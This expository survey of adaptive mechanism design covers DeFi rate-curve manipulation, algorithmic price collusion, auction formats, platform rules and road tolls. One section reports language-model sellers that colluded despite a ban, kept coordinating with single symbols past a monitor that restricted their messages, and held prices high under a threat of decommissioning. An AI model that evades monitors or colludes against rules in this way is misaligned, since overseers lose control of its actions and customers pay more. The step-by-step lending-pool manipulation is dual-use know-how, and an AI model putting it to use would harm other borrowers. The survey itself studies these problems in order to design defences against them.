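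The test can catch a miner that drops to a fifth of its commitment for a week, while a miner that reports honestly has less than a 0.3% chance of failing it in a year. In simulations, block times stayed closer to the target than under Bitcoin Cash's moving average, even when miners were willing to give up a quarter of their bond to switch. The scheme works only while the bond is worth more to the miner than moving elsewhere, and this version can't handle miners with less than 1% of the total.

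### Interest rates that respond to borrowing

Doger and Ulukus also describe research on how miners can profit from blockchain lending platforms by changing the speed of blocks. Some platforms measure time by the clock and others by the number of blocks, so a miner who changes that speed can gain by borrowing on one platform and depositing on another. The platforms' own feedback rules offer a more direct way to profit.

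On a lending platform, lenders put money into a common pool, and borrowers take loans from it against collateral worth more than the loan. Utilisation is the share of the pool on loan. Most platforms set the interest rate with a fixed curve that depends only on current utilisation. For example, the borrowers' rate might be 0.10 times utilisation, which is 5% when half the pool is on loan. A badly chosen curve leaves too much money idle or too little for lenders who want to withdraw.

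An adaptive curve changes the multiplier to steer utilisation towards a target. On these platforms, proportional control means that the multiplier changes in proportion to the gap between utilisation and the target, whereas engineers usually use the term when the setting itself is proportional to the gap. Suppose the multiplier is 0.10, the target is 50% and the step size is 0.1. At 60% utilisation, the gap is 0.1, so the multiplier rises by 0.01 to 0.11, and the rate goes from 6% to 6.6%. The rate keeps rising every round until borrowers repay or lenders add money.

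Integral control also responds to past gaps, which keeps a brief change from having its full effect at once. Suppose the rule adds 0.02 times the sum of the last five gaps. If utilisation was 60% in all five rounds, the sum is 0.5 and the multiplier rises by another 0.01. If it was 40% in all five, the integral term lowers the multiplier by 0.01 and cancels the proportional response to the current 60%.

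### Pushing up the rate

*Attacks on Dynamic DeFi Interest Rate Curves* (Chitra, Erins and Kulkarni, 2023) describes how a participant could manipulate a proportional curve in three steps.

1. The attacker borrows enough to double utilisation from its target level, and the multiplier jumps.
2. It deposits money until utilisation is back at the target. At the target, the rule makes no further change, so the multiplier stays high.
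3. It reduces the loan and the deposit together, keeping utilisation at the target throughout, and collects interest at the raised rate.

Ethereum's base fee has the same weakness, since an empty block lowers the fee and target-sized blocks then leave it at the lower level. Chitra and colleagues calculate that if other users' borrowing was already at the target, the lending attack is profitable when lenders receive more than a third of the interest borrowers pay and the attacker holds its position long enough. If lenders receive 90%, the attacker must hold it for at least four rounds. With no other borrowers, the attack is never profitable, because the attacker would be paying interest to itself and the platform would keep part of it.

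These conditions are too favourable to the attacker because the formula for its income includes interest on the whole pool, including earlier lenders' deposits. If we count only the attacker's own deposit, the trade can't make a profit. At a target of 50%, the attacker must borrow 1 coin for every 2 it deposits. Its deposit then earns at most the interest on 1 borrowed coin, which is the same interest it pays on its loan.

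But Chitra and colleagues note that a participant who already has money in the pool would gain more, and the manipulation can work for such a lender. Suppose a pool holds 100 coins, of which one lender owns 40, and other people have borrowed 50. The lender borrows the remaining 50 for one round and then repays them. The table shows the borrowers' rate with the numbers above, assuming nobody else reacts.

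| | Utilisation | Fixed curve | Proportional | Proportional and integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| During the loan | 100% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| One round later | 50% | 5% | 7.5% | 8% |
| Five rounds later | 50% | 5% | 7.5% | 10% |

On the fixed curve, the rate returns to 5% as soon as the lender repays, but on the proportional curve the other borrowers keep paying 7.5%. If lenders receive 90% of the interest, this lender recovers the cost of the manipulation in about seven rounds and profits in every round after that. A round may be as short as one block.

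Chitra and colleagues find that adding an integral term makes their attack considerably more expensive. The rate keeps moving for as many rounds as the term covers, and the attacker has to hold both the loan and the deposit until it settles, probably paying more interest than it receives. They add that more elaborate strategies exist against such a curve. The table shows that a simple one may be enough for a lender who is already in the pool. The lender repays the loan at once, and the spike keeps raising the rate for five more rounds. The integral term is therefore a good defence against an attacker who must keep borrowing while the rate adjusts, but it can amplify a spike that the attacker has to sustain for only one round.

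### How other users respond

The attack depends on how strongly other users react to the rate, which economists call elasticity. Chitra and colleagues assume the worst case, in which nobody else reacts, and cite evidence that many users of these platforms behave this way. If the rise from 5% to 7.5% in the example leads borrowers to repay 10 of their 50 coins, utilisation falls to 40% and the multiplier starts to drop. On the proportional curve, the lender earns about 10% less in the next round than before the manipulation, and its income keeps falling while utilisation stays at 40%. New lenders attracted by the high rate would have a similar effect.

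Software agents that compare rates continuously would thus make lending pools harder to manipulate, provided they act for many separate users. In mining, the same quick reactions caused the trouble, because machines joined and left faster than the difficulty could adjust. Fast participants help when their response returns the parameter to its proper level, but do harm when the rule is so slow that they can profit from an error before it is corrected.

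### Defences that use up the gain

Adaptive curves are meant to improve capital efficiency, meaning that less money sits idle for a given amount of lending. Chitra and colleagues argue that protecting these curves can cancel that improvement. The attack is barely profitable when deposits far exceed loans, but then most of the pool is idle. A minimum period for loans and deposits makes manipulation expensive, but also ties up honest users' money. A cap on new deposits after a sudden rise in the rate limits what an attacker can collect, but keeps out other lenders just when borrowers need them.

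The platform can also keep more of the interest. Under one of the paper's conditions, a platform with a 50% target would have to keep at least half of what borrowers pay. Chitra and colleagues expect this to make users less responsive to rates, which would make the attack more profitable again.

They conclude that an adaptive curve with these defences can be less efficient than a fixed one unless users respond strongly to rates. The argument is theoretical, with no measurements from comparable platforms. Because of the error in the income formula, it probably overstates how much protection is needed against newcomers, though it still applies to large existing lenders. As an improvement, they propose a rule that measures how strongly users respond and adjusts the rate accordingly, but a participant could try to distort that measurement as well.

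When the paper appeared in July 2023, Mars Protocol had put a proportional curve into operation, while Euler Finance, the other main project in this area, was waiting for further research. Mars keeps its multiplier between fixed limits. In the example, an upper limit of 0.12 would hold the rate after the manipulation to 6% instead of 7.5%. If the limit didn't also reduce the lender's costs, the lender would need more than twice as long to recover them. The limit would also stop the rate from rising above 12%, even if every coin in the pool were on loan and lenders were waiting to withdraw.

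## Pricing and bidding algorithms under platform rules

Pricing and bidding programs that learn by trial and error can end up with prices as favourable to themselves as if they had planned them, even when nobody has told them to cooperate. The platform usually can't change how the programs learn, but it chooses the auction format, how much they see of each other's prices, and which sellers customers see first.

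### Q-learning and high prices

Much of this research uses Q-learning. A Q-learning seller keeps a table with a score for every price in every situation, where the situation might be the prices both sellers charged last time. Each score estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price now and the best-scoring prices afterwards. After each round, the seller updates one score:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit now + δ × best score in the next situation).

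α is the learning rate and δ is the discount factor. With an old score of 10, a profit of 2, a best next score of 12, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.95, the new score is 10.34. The seller usually charges the price with the highest score but sometimes tries a random one, less often over time.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two such sellers compete in a simulated market. Each had 15 prices to choose from, a one-round memory and a discount factor of 0.95. Because their products differed somewhat, the competitive price was about 1.47, above the unit cost of 1. A cartel would have charged about 1.9. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, with 1,000 sessions each, the sellers gained on average 70% to 90% of the extra profit a cartel would have made.

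The sellers had learned to retaliate. When one cut its price, the other punished it for a while, and both then gradually returned to the old prices. Sellers with a discount factor of 0.35 gained only 16% of the cartel's extra profit, and sellers with no memory of past prices also priced almost competitively. Both results fit the theory that the threat of retaliation keeps prices high.

The sellers learned very slowly. In the middle of the range of settings, they took 850,000 rounds on average to settle, which would be 97 years for a shop that changes its price every hour. Prices started to rise much earlier, however.

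Later work cited in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that the result also depended on the amount of exploration, the market, and whether both sellers used the same algorithm. The paper's own tests paired seven standard learning algorithms in all 28 combinations, with identical products, so the cheaper seller got every customer. After 10 million rounds, prices were competitive in 25 of the 28 markets. This doesn't refute Calvano and colleagues, because the tests left out Q-learning and identical products make undercutting more tempting, but it does show that learning sellers don't necessarily collude.

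### Auction formats for learning bidders

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learning bidders compete for an item worth 1 to each of them, with bids from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. They tested first-price and second-price auctions, running 1,000 experiments of a million auctions for each format. In a one-time auction of either format, both bidders should bid 0.95. They did so in the second-price auctions, and the seller earned 0.95. In the first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, the seller earned only 0.24 on average.

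These bidders stored one score per bid and nothing else about the past, so they couldn't have learned to retaliate. Their bids stayed low because they returned to low bids after trying higher ones. Suppose both bid 0.20, so each wins half the time and earns 0.40 per auction. One tries 0.25, wins every time and earns 0.75. The other now earns nothing, tries other bids and eventually matches 0.25. Each then earns 0.375, which is less than the stored score for 0.20 implies, so both go back to 0.20.

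In a second-price auction, a winning bidder pays the same however high it bids, so it has no incentive to lower its bid towards its rival's. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation against others. Second-price bidders that started at 0.40 did not stay there, which rules out the explanation that they never found the low bids. When the researchers biased the bidders' exploration towards low bids, second-price bids fell too.

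Announcing the winning bid lets bidding algorithms correct the scores they store for each possible bid. An algorithm that receives a rival's winning bid of 0.25 can calculate that 0.20 would have earned nothing, and lower the score for 0.20 without trying it. In the simulations, this brought first-price bids close to the competitive level. Google began telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won in 2019, when it moved its display advertising exchange to first-price auctions.

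This remedy would be risky in the market of Calvano and colleagues, where a seller must see a price cut to punish it. A platform would need to know how its participants use information before deciding how much to reveal. It also shouldn't expect a revenue gap as large as 0.95 against 0.24, because *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) ties the low first-price revenue to particular set-ups in which all bidders use the same kind of Q-learning.

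### Misreporting to one's own agent

Many advertisers don't place their own bids. They tell a bidding agent what a customer is worth to them, and the agent learns how to bid. Kolumbus and Nisan (2022) show in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* that a user may gain by lying to the agent about this value.

One example has two firms whose agents decide how much to produce. In round numbers, the price is 100 minus the total number of units produced, and each unit costs either firm 50 to make. Each firm tells its agent a cost, and the agents use low-regret algorithms to learn the equilibrium for the costs they were given.

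| | Cost A reports | Cost B reports | Price | A's true profit | B's true profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 50 | 50 | 66.7 | 278 | 278 |
| Only A lies | 37.5 | 50 | 62.5 | 313 | 156 |
| Both lie | 40 | 40 | 60 | 200 | 200 |

If A understates its cost, its agent produces 25 units instead of 16.7. This raises A's profit only because B's agent learns to cut its output to 12.5 units. Understating the cost commits A's agent to high output, which makes A the first mover in a Stackelberg game. B has the same incentive to understate its cost, and when both do, both earn less than they would by being honest. Their customers pay less, so the platform may not object.

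Kolumbus and Nisan proved that even a user with a dominant strategy can gain from lying to their agent if committing to a different strategy would bring a better outcome. In a companion paper, *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), they found that users of low-regret agents gain from misreporting their values in second-price auctions, even though honest bidding is dominant for people who bid directly. In first-price auctions, users of these agents prefer to report truthfully, while people who bid directly gain from misreporting.

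The usual proof that advertisers do best by reporting their values honestly takes the other bids as given. But when an advertiser reports its value to a learning agent, the report changes how that agent bids over thousands of auctions, and rivals' agents learn from those bids. For example, an advertiser that exaggerates its value may get its agent to bid high sooner. A rival's agent that keeps losing may then never learn to bid the rival's full value, so the winner pays less.

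A platform that puts learning agents between its users and a truthful auction therefore can't rely on the original theorem. It would have to prove again that users have no reason to lie, for the whole system including the agents. Neither format is better for both revenue and honesty, since second-price auctions earned more from Q-learning bidders but gave users of low-regret agents a reason to lie.

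### Steering customers to cheaper sellers

An online marketplace can reward a seller for cutting its price by showing it to more customers. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) derives two such rules and then tests them on Q-learning sellers.

The simpler rule, price-directed prominence, shows customers only a fixed number of the cheapest sellers. If sellers compete, this drives prices down to cost. Customers have fewer products to choose from, but they are better off overall as long as the platform shows more than about 37% of the sellers.

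Patient sellers can still collude under this rule. Suppose the platform shows only the cheaper of two sellers, choosing at random if their prices are equal, and total profit at the cartel price is 100 per round. A seller that keeps to the cartel price earns 50 per round on average. If it undercuts slightly, it earns almost 100 once and then nothing, because its rival retaliates by selling at cost. Colluding is therefore better for any discount factor above 0.5, a condition easily met by software that can change its prices within seconds. The cartel price is lower than without the rule, but not by enough to make up for the lost choice, so customers are worse off.

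Under dynamic price-directed prominence, a seller that cuts its price keeps the extra customers in later rounds as long as it doesn't raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a set cushion. If a seller cuts its price from 1.90 to 1.80 and the cushion is 0.30, a rival has to go below 1.50 to win the customers back. This makes retaliation expensive, so the threat of it no longer deters price cuts. Johnson and colleagues proved that sellers can't sustain collusion under this rule, even with discount factors close to 1.

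The simulation results mostly matched the theory. Under the simple rule, prices fell, but sometimes by too little to compensate customers for the loss of variety, especially when sellers were patient. In the best cases, customers gained more than 35%. Under the dynamic rule, prices fell much further, and customers sometimes gained more than 75%. In the published version, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) add that such gains may require a platform to treat sellers unequally, because favouring one of them makes it harder for the algorithms to take turns and split the profits. A platform might find it hard to justify this to the seller it disfavours.

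Both rules are easy to operate because they compare sellers with each other and need no estimate of sellers' costs. Lower prices on the platform may have causes other than these rules. In Zhao's simulations in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, algorithms that set both prices and advertising bids still colluded, but when customers considered only a few products, prices could be lower than without the algorithms.

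### A rule trained against learning sellers

In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022) trained a platform to set a price threshold using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy to raise a reward. The platform shows every seller whose price is at or below the threshold. In one version the threshold is a single number, and in the other it depends on the sellers' current prices.

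The platform was designed to learn slowly. It kept each candidate rule in place for 50,000 rounds while two Q-learning sellers adapted to it, and received no reward for those rounds. Its reward came from customers' welfare over the next 30 rounds, after which it updated. Training took 50 million rounds, enough for about 1,000 updates.

With this schedule, both versions reached almost the best possible result. The platform showed both sellers, and both charged about 1.24, the lowest available price that covered their cost of 1. The trained rules clearly beat the two derived ones. But when the platform learned at the same time as the sellers and collected a reward in every round, it did no better than dynamic price-directed prominence. It also failed when it randomised its decisions while the sellers were adapting, because they couldn't learn what they were responding to. Success therefore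 depended on the platform committing to its rule and changing it much more slowly than the sellers adapted.

Part of the trained rules' advantage came from showing two sellers, not from training. Two sellers charging 1.24 give customers a surplus of 0.94, while one seller at the same price gives them only 0.77. A rule that shows a single seller therefore couldn't have matched the trained rules even if it had eliminated collusion. Brero and colleagues proved that a constant threshold just above cost gives customers almost the largest possible surplus in equilibrium, so a designer who knew the sellers' costs could have derived the winning rule analytically.

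In a harder test, the sellers' costs rose after training from 1 to 1.38 or 1.67. The single threshold then shut out every seller whose price covered its costs, and customers' surplus fell to zero. The version that responds to prices did much better, provided the sellers quoted random prices in 40% of the scored rounds during training. It learned to admit sellers with higher prices when prices were generally high, while still holding prices down at the original cost.

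That flexibility could be a weakness. Two low-cost sellers might be treated like high-cost sellers if both asked the prices that high-cost sellers would. The Q-learning sellers in the experiment didn't find a way to do this consistently. Brero and colleagues varied the sellers' costs and let the sellers restart their exploration at random times, but didn't test sellers that used another algorithm or that understood the rule and planned around it. Johnson and colleagues also used Q-learners in their simulations, though their theorem about patient sellers doesn't depend on how the sellers learn.

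Brero and colleagues describe one set of experiments as learning "in the wild" because the platform saw only prices, not the sellers' internal scores. The platform did about as well as it did with the scores. Training on a real market would still be impractical, because 50 million rounds would take 95 years if prices changed every minute. A platform would therefore have to train its rule on simulated sellers and hope that real ones resemble them.

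### Language models as sellers

Language models can find high prices without hundreds of thousands of rounds. Bichler and colleagues tested two main ways of using them. In the first, the model sets a price every round and sees the full recent history, including its rival's prices. In the second, it sees a summary of its own results and chooses a probability for each possible price, and these probabilities apply for the next 25 or 50 rounds.

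With identical products, two sellers of the first kind kept prices high. Customers received 15% of the total gains from trade, compared with 95% when both sellers were of the second kind. The researchers then changed one feature at a time in a market with differentiated products. Having the model choose probabilities instead of a price made little difference. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the excess over the competitive price, as did replacing the full history with a summary. Doing both lowered the excess further, and the complete second set-up reduced it to 13% of the gap between the competitive and cartel prices.

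The written plans of the first kind of agent help explain the difference. In them, the agents often reasoned that a price cut would lead the rival to lower its prices later, and they sometimes rejected a profitable cut for that reason. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reaches its decision, but here they match what the agents did. The agents behaved like patient agents, and the information they could see affected how far they succeeded.

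Mixed markets are less predictable, which may weaken the case for a platform to hide prices. The table shows prices in the last 100 of 300 rounds for sellers of identical products. "Full-history" agents are of the first kind. "Summary" agents choose probabilities from a summary, but do so every round. The highest possible price is 0.36, and with three or more sellers, prices up to about 0.11 count as competitive.

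| Sellers | Average market price |
|---|---|
| One full-history, one summary agent that sees its rival's prices | 0.36 |
| The same pair, with the summary agent unable to see its rival's prices | 0.26 |
| Three sellers, with both kinds present | 0.11–0.12 |
| Three full-history agents | 0.26 |
| Four full-history agents | 0.36 |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences between rows may be partly due to chance. Still, hiding prices from one seller didn't make the market competitive. The full-history agent kept its price high most of the time, and the other agent learned from its own sales that it could charge almost as much.

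In another run, a full-history agent competed with a seller that followed a simple tuning rule, raising its price by one step after a sale and lowering it by one step after a round without one. From the third round on, the agent matched the rival's price. Tied sellers split the customers, so each tie gave the rival a sale. The rival then raised its price, and the agent followed. Both reached the highest possible price by round 21. An agent could drive up a platform's fee in the same way if the platform tuned the fee in response to sales.

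Language models aren't always this effective. Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, tested eleven of them against three automated sellers that raise their margins after a win and lower them after a loss. The best model earned less than a third of what it could have made with full knowledge of its customers and rivals. But a platform shouldn't count on its sellers being poor at pricing, because GPT-5.4 earned about seven times as much with high reasoning effort as with none, and newer models have appeared since.

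### When the owner's threat outweighs the platform's

A platform can also forbid and penalise collusion. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, tried this in a simulated metals market with five buyers and five sellers, all language models. In a double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid meets or exceeds an asking price. Each lot cost the sellers 80 and was worth 100 to the buyers, so the researchers took 90 as the competitive price. The sellers discussed below all ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

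In some sessions, a monitor read the sellers' messages, and the sellers were warned that they could lose their trading licences for colluding. In others, their chief executive told them that management was tracking the average price of their trades and would decommission them if margins were too low. The last column shows the number of trades, estimated from the sellers' profits and average margins.

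| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Approximate trades, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | 87.7 | 613 | 80 |
| Messages allowed | 90.5 | 451 | 43 |
| Messages and monitor | 86.2 | 365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | 96.3 | 378 | 23 |
| Messages, monitor and pressure | 96.2 | 450 | 28 |

The monitor lowered prices when it was the only pressure on the sellers, but made almost no difference once the chief executive had threatened them. After it detected collusion, it limited messages to five characters, but some sellers carried on with single symbols such as a downward arrow. The sellers had been told that their average price would be tracked, and they kept it high even though they sold too little to profit from it.

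Each condition had only about ten sessions, so the small differences, such as the effect of messages on price, could be due to chance. The effect of the chief executive's threat is too large for that. The high prices may not count as collusion, since a seller threatened with shutdown might keep its price high without coordinating with anyone. Either way, a platform that modelled these agents as profit maximisers would set the wrong penalty, because their owner had given them a different goal.

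### Choosing a rule for sellers that can reason

None of these experiments tested language-model sellers under a demand-steering rule, whether derived or trained. Dynamic price-directed prominence looks the most promising, because the full-history agents sometimes declined to cut prices for fear of retaliation, and this rule makes retaliation expensive. A language model could also read the rule and respond within a few rounds, whereas a Q-learning seller would need thousands. But the rule might do little about uncompetitive prices that don't depend on retaliation, such as the low bids in the first-price auctions or the high asking prices of sellers under threat.

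The case for using trained rules against strategic agents is weaker than the case for derived rules. Trained rules got the best results when the market matched the simulation, and the more flexible version handled a change that made the fixed threshold ineffective. But they haven't been tested against unfamiliar kinds of sellers, and sellers could manipulate a threshold that rises with prices. A derived rule's theorem can cover sellers that nobody has simulated, but a constant threshold that depends on a cost estimate fails when the estimate is wrong.

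A platform could reasonably use training to search for a good rule and then keep it fixed. It would train against many kinds of sellers, including language models with different memories and instructions, and check whether sellers acting together can push the threshold up. It would then publish the rule and leave it unchanged long enough for sellers to adapt, since the platform that kept adjusting while its sellers were still learning did no better than one using a rule derived by hand.

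## Congestion tolls that adjust with a convergence proof

In simulations, the trained pricing platform did well only when it changed its rule much more slowly than the sellers adapted. For road tolls, by contrast, a theorem shows that a toll can start from a guess, adjust in response to traffic, and converge to the value an economist with full information would calculate.

### Two roads

Suppose everyone in a town drives to the same place each morning by one of two roads. The first takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, and the second always takes 1 hour. Without a toll, everyone takes the first road, because it is never slower than the second, and the average trip takes 1 hour. For any share x, the average trip takes x² + (1 − x) hours, which reaches its minimum of 0.75 hours when half the drivers take each road.

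Drivers crowd the first road because they ignore the delay they cause others, and a toll can make them take it into account. If we measure the toll p in hours, drivers switch roads until x + p = 1, so x = 1 − p. Total delay is lowest at x = 0.5, so the derived toll is 0.5.

A designer can also reach 0.5 with a tuning rule:

new toll = (1 − k) × old toll + k × x.

Here k is the step size, and x is the total delay one more driver causes everyone else on the first road. Substituting x = 1 − p shows that each update multiplies the toll's distance from 0.5 by 1 − 2k. With k = 0.1, a toll that starts at 0 rises to 0.1, 0.18 and then 0.244, and reaches 0.446 after ten updates.

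The rule uses only the traffic count and the rate at which the first road slows down, so it works without information about the second road or how drivers choose between the two. If the second road improves to 0.8 hours, the best toll becomes 0.4, and the rule adjusts the toll to that value. A constant toll of 0.5 would now send too many drivers to the second road, but this would raise the average travel time only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.65 hours.

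The designer still needs to know how much drivers would pay to save an hour. If they would pay twice the assumed amount, the toll deters too few of them, and the rule settles with two thirds of the drivers on the first road and an average trip of 0.78 hours.

### Charging for the delay a driver causes

*Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) extends this rule to road networks and many other games. It replaces x with the externality, which is the cost of a participant's action to society minus its cost to the participant. On a road, this is the traffic multiplied by the extra travel time each additional car causes.

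If the toll stops changing, it must equal the externality. Drivers then pay the full social cost of their choices, so the split they prefer is also the best for everybody. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that exactly one such toll exists under fairly standard conditions on costs. The designer doesn't need to know how participants learn, as long as their learning would settle at a Nash equilibrium if the toll stayed fixed.

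The proof uses two timescales, as do some methods for training AI systems. At update n, drivers might move a fraction n^(−0.6) of the way towards their new choice, while the toll moves a fraction n^(−0.9) of the way towards the externality. Both fractions shrink slowly enough that the drivers' choices and the toll can still move any distance. The toll's step also becomes negligible compared with the drivers', so drivers stay close to equilibrium as the toll changes.

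For road networks, the theorem guarantees convergence only if the toll starts close enough to the right value and every lowest-cost route at the optimum carries some traffic. The guarantee holds from any starting point in some games with quadratic costs, where participants affect each other symmetrically and not too strongly.

The steps have to shrink because the size of a safe constant step depends on the road. Suppose the first road takes x⁴ hours instead of x. The best toll is then 0.8, and each update multiplies the error by 1 − 5k. A step of k = 0.5, which would reach the right toll in one update in the original example, now multiplies the error by −1.5. The toll overshoots by more each time, until the road is empty every other round.

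But shrinking steps also make the toll slow to adapt to change, which is much of the reason for tuning it. If the second road improves after 1,000 updates, the toll in the original example needs about 190 more updates to move halfway to its new value. With a constant step of 0.1, it would need about three. The theorem applies to a town that stays the same, where a designer could eventually have measured everything and set a fixed toll.

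Charging for the externality has a clear advantage over the more obvious method, which changes the toll in whatever direction reduces total travel time. Maheshwari and colleagues give an example with two identical roads, each taking x hours when a share x of drivers use it. If the tolls differ by more than 1, everyone takes the cheaper road, and a small change in either toll has no effect. The obvious method therefore stops adjusting the tolls, leaving the average trip at 1 hour when it could be 0.5. The externality rule keeps lowering the toll on the empty road and raising it on the full one. From tolls of 1.5 and 0, with a step of 0.1, some drivers switch after three updates.

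### Probing to learn what agents want

The externality rule assumes that the designer can observe or calculate the costs people impose on each other. In *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), the designer knows which actions it wants but not which incentives would persuade the agents to take them, so it learns by trying different ones.

For example, suppose a grid operator wants a household to use 3 units of electricity. It charges the household p for each unit above 3 and pays it p for each unit below. The household's benefit from using x units is 12x − x², which the operator doesn't know. The household uses electricity until the value of a little more falls to p per unit. It uses 6 units when p is 0 and 5 when p is 2, so this value is 0 at 6 units and 2 at 5. If the value falls along a straight line, it must be 6 at 3 units, and the operator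 should set p to 6.

With noisy data and many interacting agents, the designer needs more than two probes. Vasileiou and colleagues draw the probes at random and fit the agents' marginal costs by least squares. They ignore responses at the limits of what an agent can do, since a household that has already switched everything off can't show how it would react to a higher charge. Between probes, the designer uses the incentive calculated from its current estimate. It probes again whenever the information it has collected falls below a threshold that rises over time.

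At the setting with the lowest regret bound, the number of probes grows as the square root of the number of rounds, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of rounds. Leaving out constants, probes take up 9% of the first 10,000 rounds and 1.4% of the first million. Regret grows at the same rate, but it is a sum of squared losses, so a loss of 0.1 counts as 0.01. Halving the error in the estimates takes about sixteen times as many rounds. The same group's shorter paper on agents who don't affect one another had a weaker guarantee, with the number of rounds raised to the power 2/3 instead of the square root.

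Agents' costs fluctuate, so they may also respond to something slightly different from the posted incentive, which biases ordinary least squares. To correct this, the designer issues each probe three times, combines two of the responses so that their separate errors cancel on average, and uses the third to check that the agents are well away from their limits. A wrong model is harder to correct. When Vasileiou and colleagues fitted polynomials to agents whose true costs were trigonometric, the error in the incentive stopped shrinking before it reached zero.

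*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents whose actions have lasting effects, such as countries that pollute a shared environment. Before each season, which lasts several periods, the designer announces payments that depend on the state of the environment and each agent's actions. The payments include small random probes that fade over time. The average loss per season and the average net amount that the designer collects or pays out both go to zero.

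### Refining a derived policy

*Optimal Control Meets Online Mechanism* combines analytical derivation with adaptive tuning. Its example is a blockchain that issues new tokens to reward staking, which means locking up tokens to help run the network. The designer chooses the issuance rate, and token holders decide whether the reward justifies staking.

The paper derives a policy from a model in which participation adjusts gradually. The policy weighs the immediate effect of issuing tokens against the value of the participation it brings later. A small neural network starts with this policy, and a tuning rule then refines the network from live observations. If an update would take the network's settings outside an allowed range, the rule moves them back into range.

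The tuning has a convergence guarantee, and in simulated economies it kept the system closer to its target than a fixed issuance rate or no action. The comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from refining the policy and how much came from starting with a good one. The approach is still attractive because, with a derived policy, the network doesn't have to learn everything through damaging mistakes.

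### What the proofs assume about agents

All of these designs rely on agents responding sincerely in some sense. In their shorter paper, Vasileiou and colleagues call immediate best responses an idealisation. Some such assumption is unavoidable. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, cites results showing that a designer's regret must grow in proportion to the number of rounds if agents may respond in any way. Helou's own design first estimates which payments will change a learning agent's behaviour, then uses them to steer it.

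*Incentive-Aware Dynamic Resource Allocation under Long-Term Cost Constraints* allows for agents who plan against the price updates. A designer allocates resources under a long-term limit on costs and adjusts internal prices to stay within it. Tests of the standard methods showed that agents could easily misreport to change later prices in their favour. The paper's method updates prices only at the end of long blocks of rounds and adds random trials that reduce the payoff from lying. Regret then grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds.

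| Design | How agents respond in the proof | Does it cover agents who plan against later updates? |
|---|---|---|
| Maheshwari and colleagues | They learn by any method that settles at equilibrium when the toll is fixed | No |
| Vasileiou and colleagues, separate agents | Each makes its myopic best response at once | No |
| Vasileiou and colleagues, interacting agents | They play the equilibrium for each new incentive at once | No |
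| Zhang and colleagues | They play the equilibrium for each season, planning over the whole season | No, they plan only within a season |
| *Optimal Control Meets Online Mechanism* | Each optimises privately, and together they move towards an equilibrium | No |
| Helou | The agent learns with low regret and explores enough | Only if it still meets these conditions |
| *Incentive-Aware Dynamic Resource Allocation* | They may misreport to influence later prices | Yes |

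Suppose the household above misleads the operator by using 4 units instead of 5 when the operator probes with a charge of 2, which leaves the household 1 worse off in that round. The operator concludes that electricity is worth only 3 per unit to the household at the target, and sets p to 3 instead of 6. In each ordinary round, the household then uses 4.5 units and is 2.25 better off than if it had been honest.

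The operator keeps missing its target by half but doesn't correct its estimate, because the algorithm learns only from probes. The household can easily recognise probes, since the charge stays the same between them. As probes become rarer, the household loses less by maintaining the lie. Also using data from ordinary rounds would expose this trick, though the household could then consistently behave as if it valued electricity less.

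### A fleet that can move the toll

The road theorem assumes each driver is too small to affect traffic. Suppose instead that one operator runs 80% of the cars in the two-road town and minimises its total travel time and tolls, while the other 20% belong to independent drivers. The table shows where the toll and traffic settle.

| | Toll | Cars on the first road | Average trip (hours) | Cost per fleet car | Toll revenue per car in town |
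|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned toll, every car chooses for itself | 0.50 | 50% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Tuned toll, fleet considers only the current round | 0.40 | 40% | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Tuned toll, fleet plans ahead | 0.35 | 35% | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| Constant toll of 0.5, fleet of either kind | 0.50 | 35% | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.18 |

Even a myopic fleet lowers the toll, because it sends too few cars down the first road. It already avoids slowing down its own cars, and the toll charges it for that delay a second time. A fleet that plans ahead sends slightly fewer cars still, to keep the toll low. This costs it a little in every round, since at a toll of 0.35 it could save money immediately by sending more cars.

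Steering mainly harms the toll authority, whose revenue falls by half. Travel times barely change and are no worse than under the constant toll, so steering is a weak reason to prefer a constant toll here. Smaller steps also make steering less attractive to an operator that discounts the future. With a discount factor of 0.99, the toll settles at about 0.35 for a step of 0.1 and at 0.39 for a step of 0.001.

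In this example, a fleet with less than half the cars can't lower the toll. Whenever it moves a car off the first road, an independent driver takes its place. That protection disappears if the independents follow one navigation service that plans for them together.

The authority could charge the fleet only for the delay it causes to others, which is 0.2 if all the independents use the first road. A myopic fleet would then choose the best split. But a patient fleet could crowd the independents off that road and then pay no toll, because it would delay nobody else. The authority would also have to know who controls each car.

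### The Rohrs counterexample

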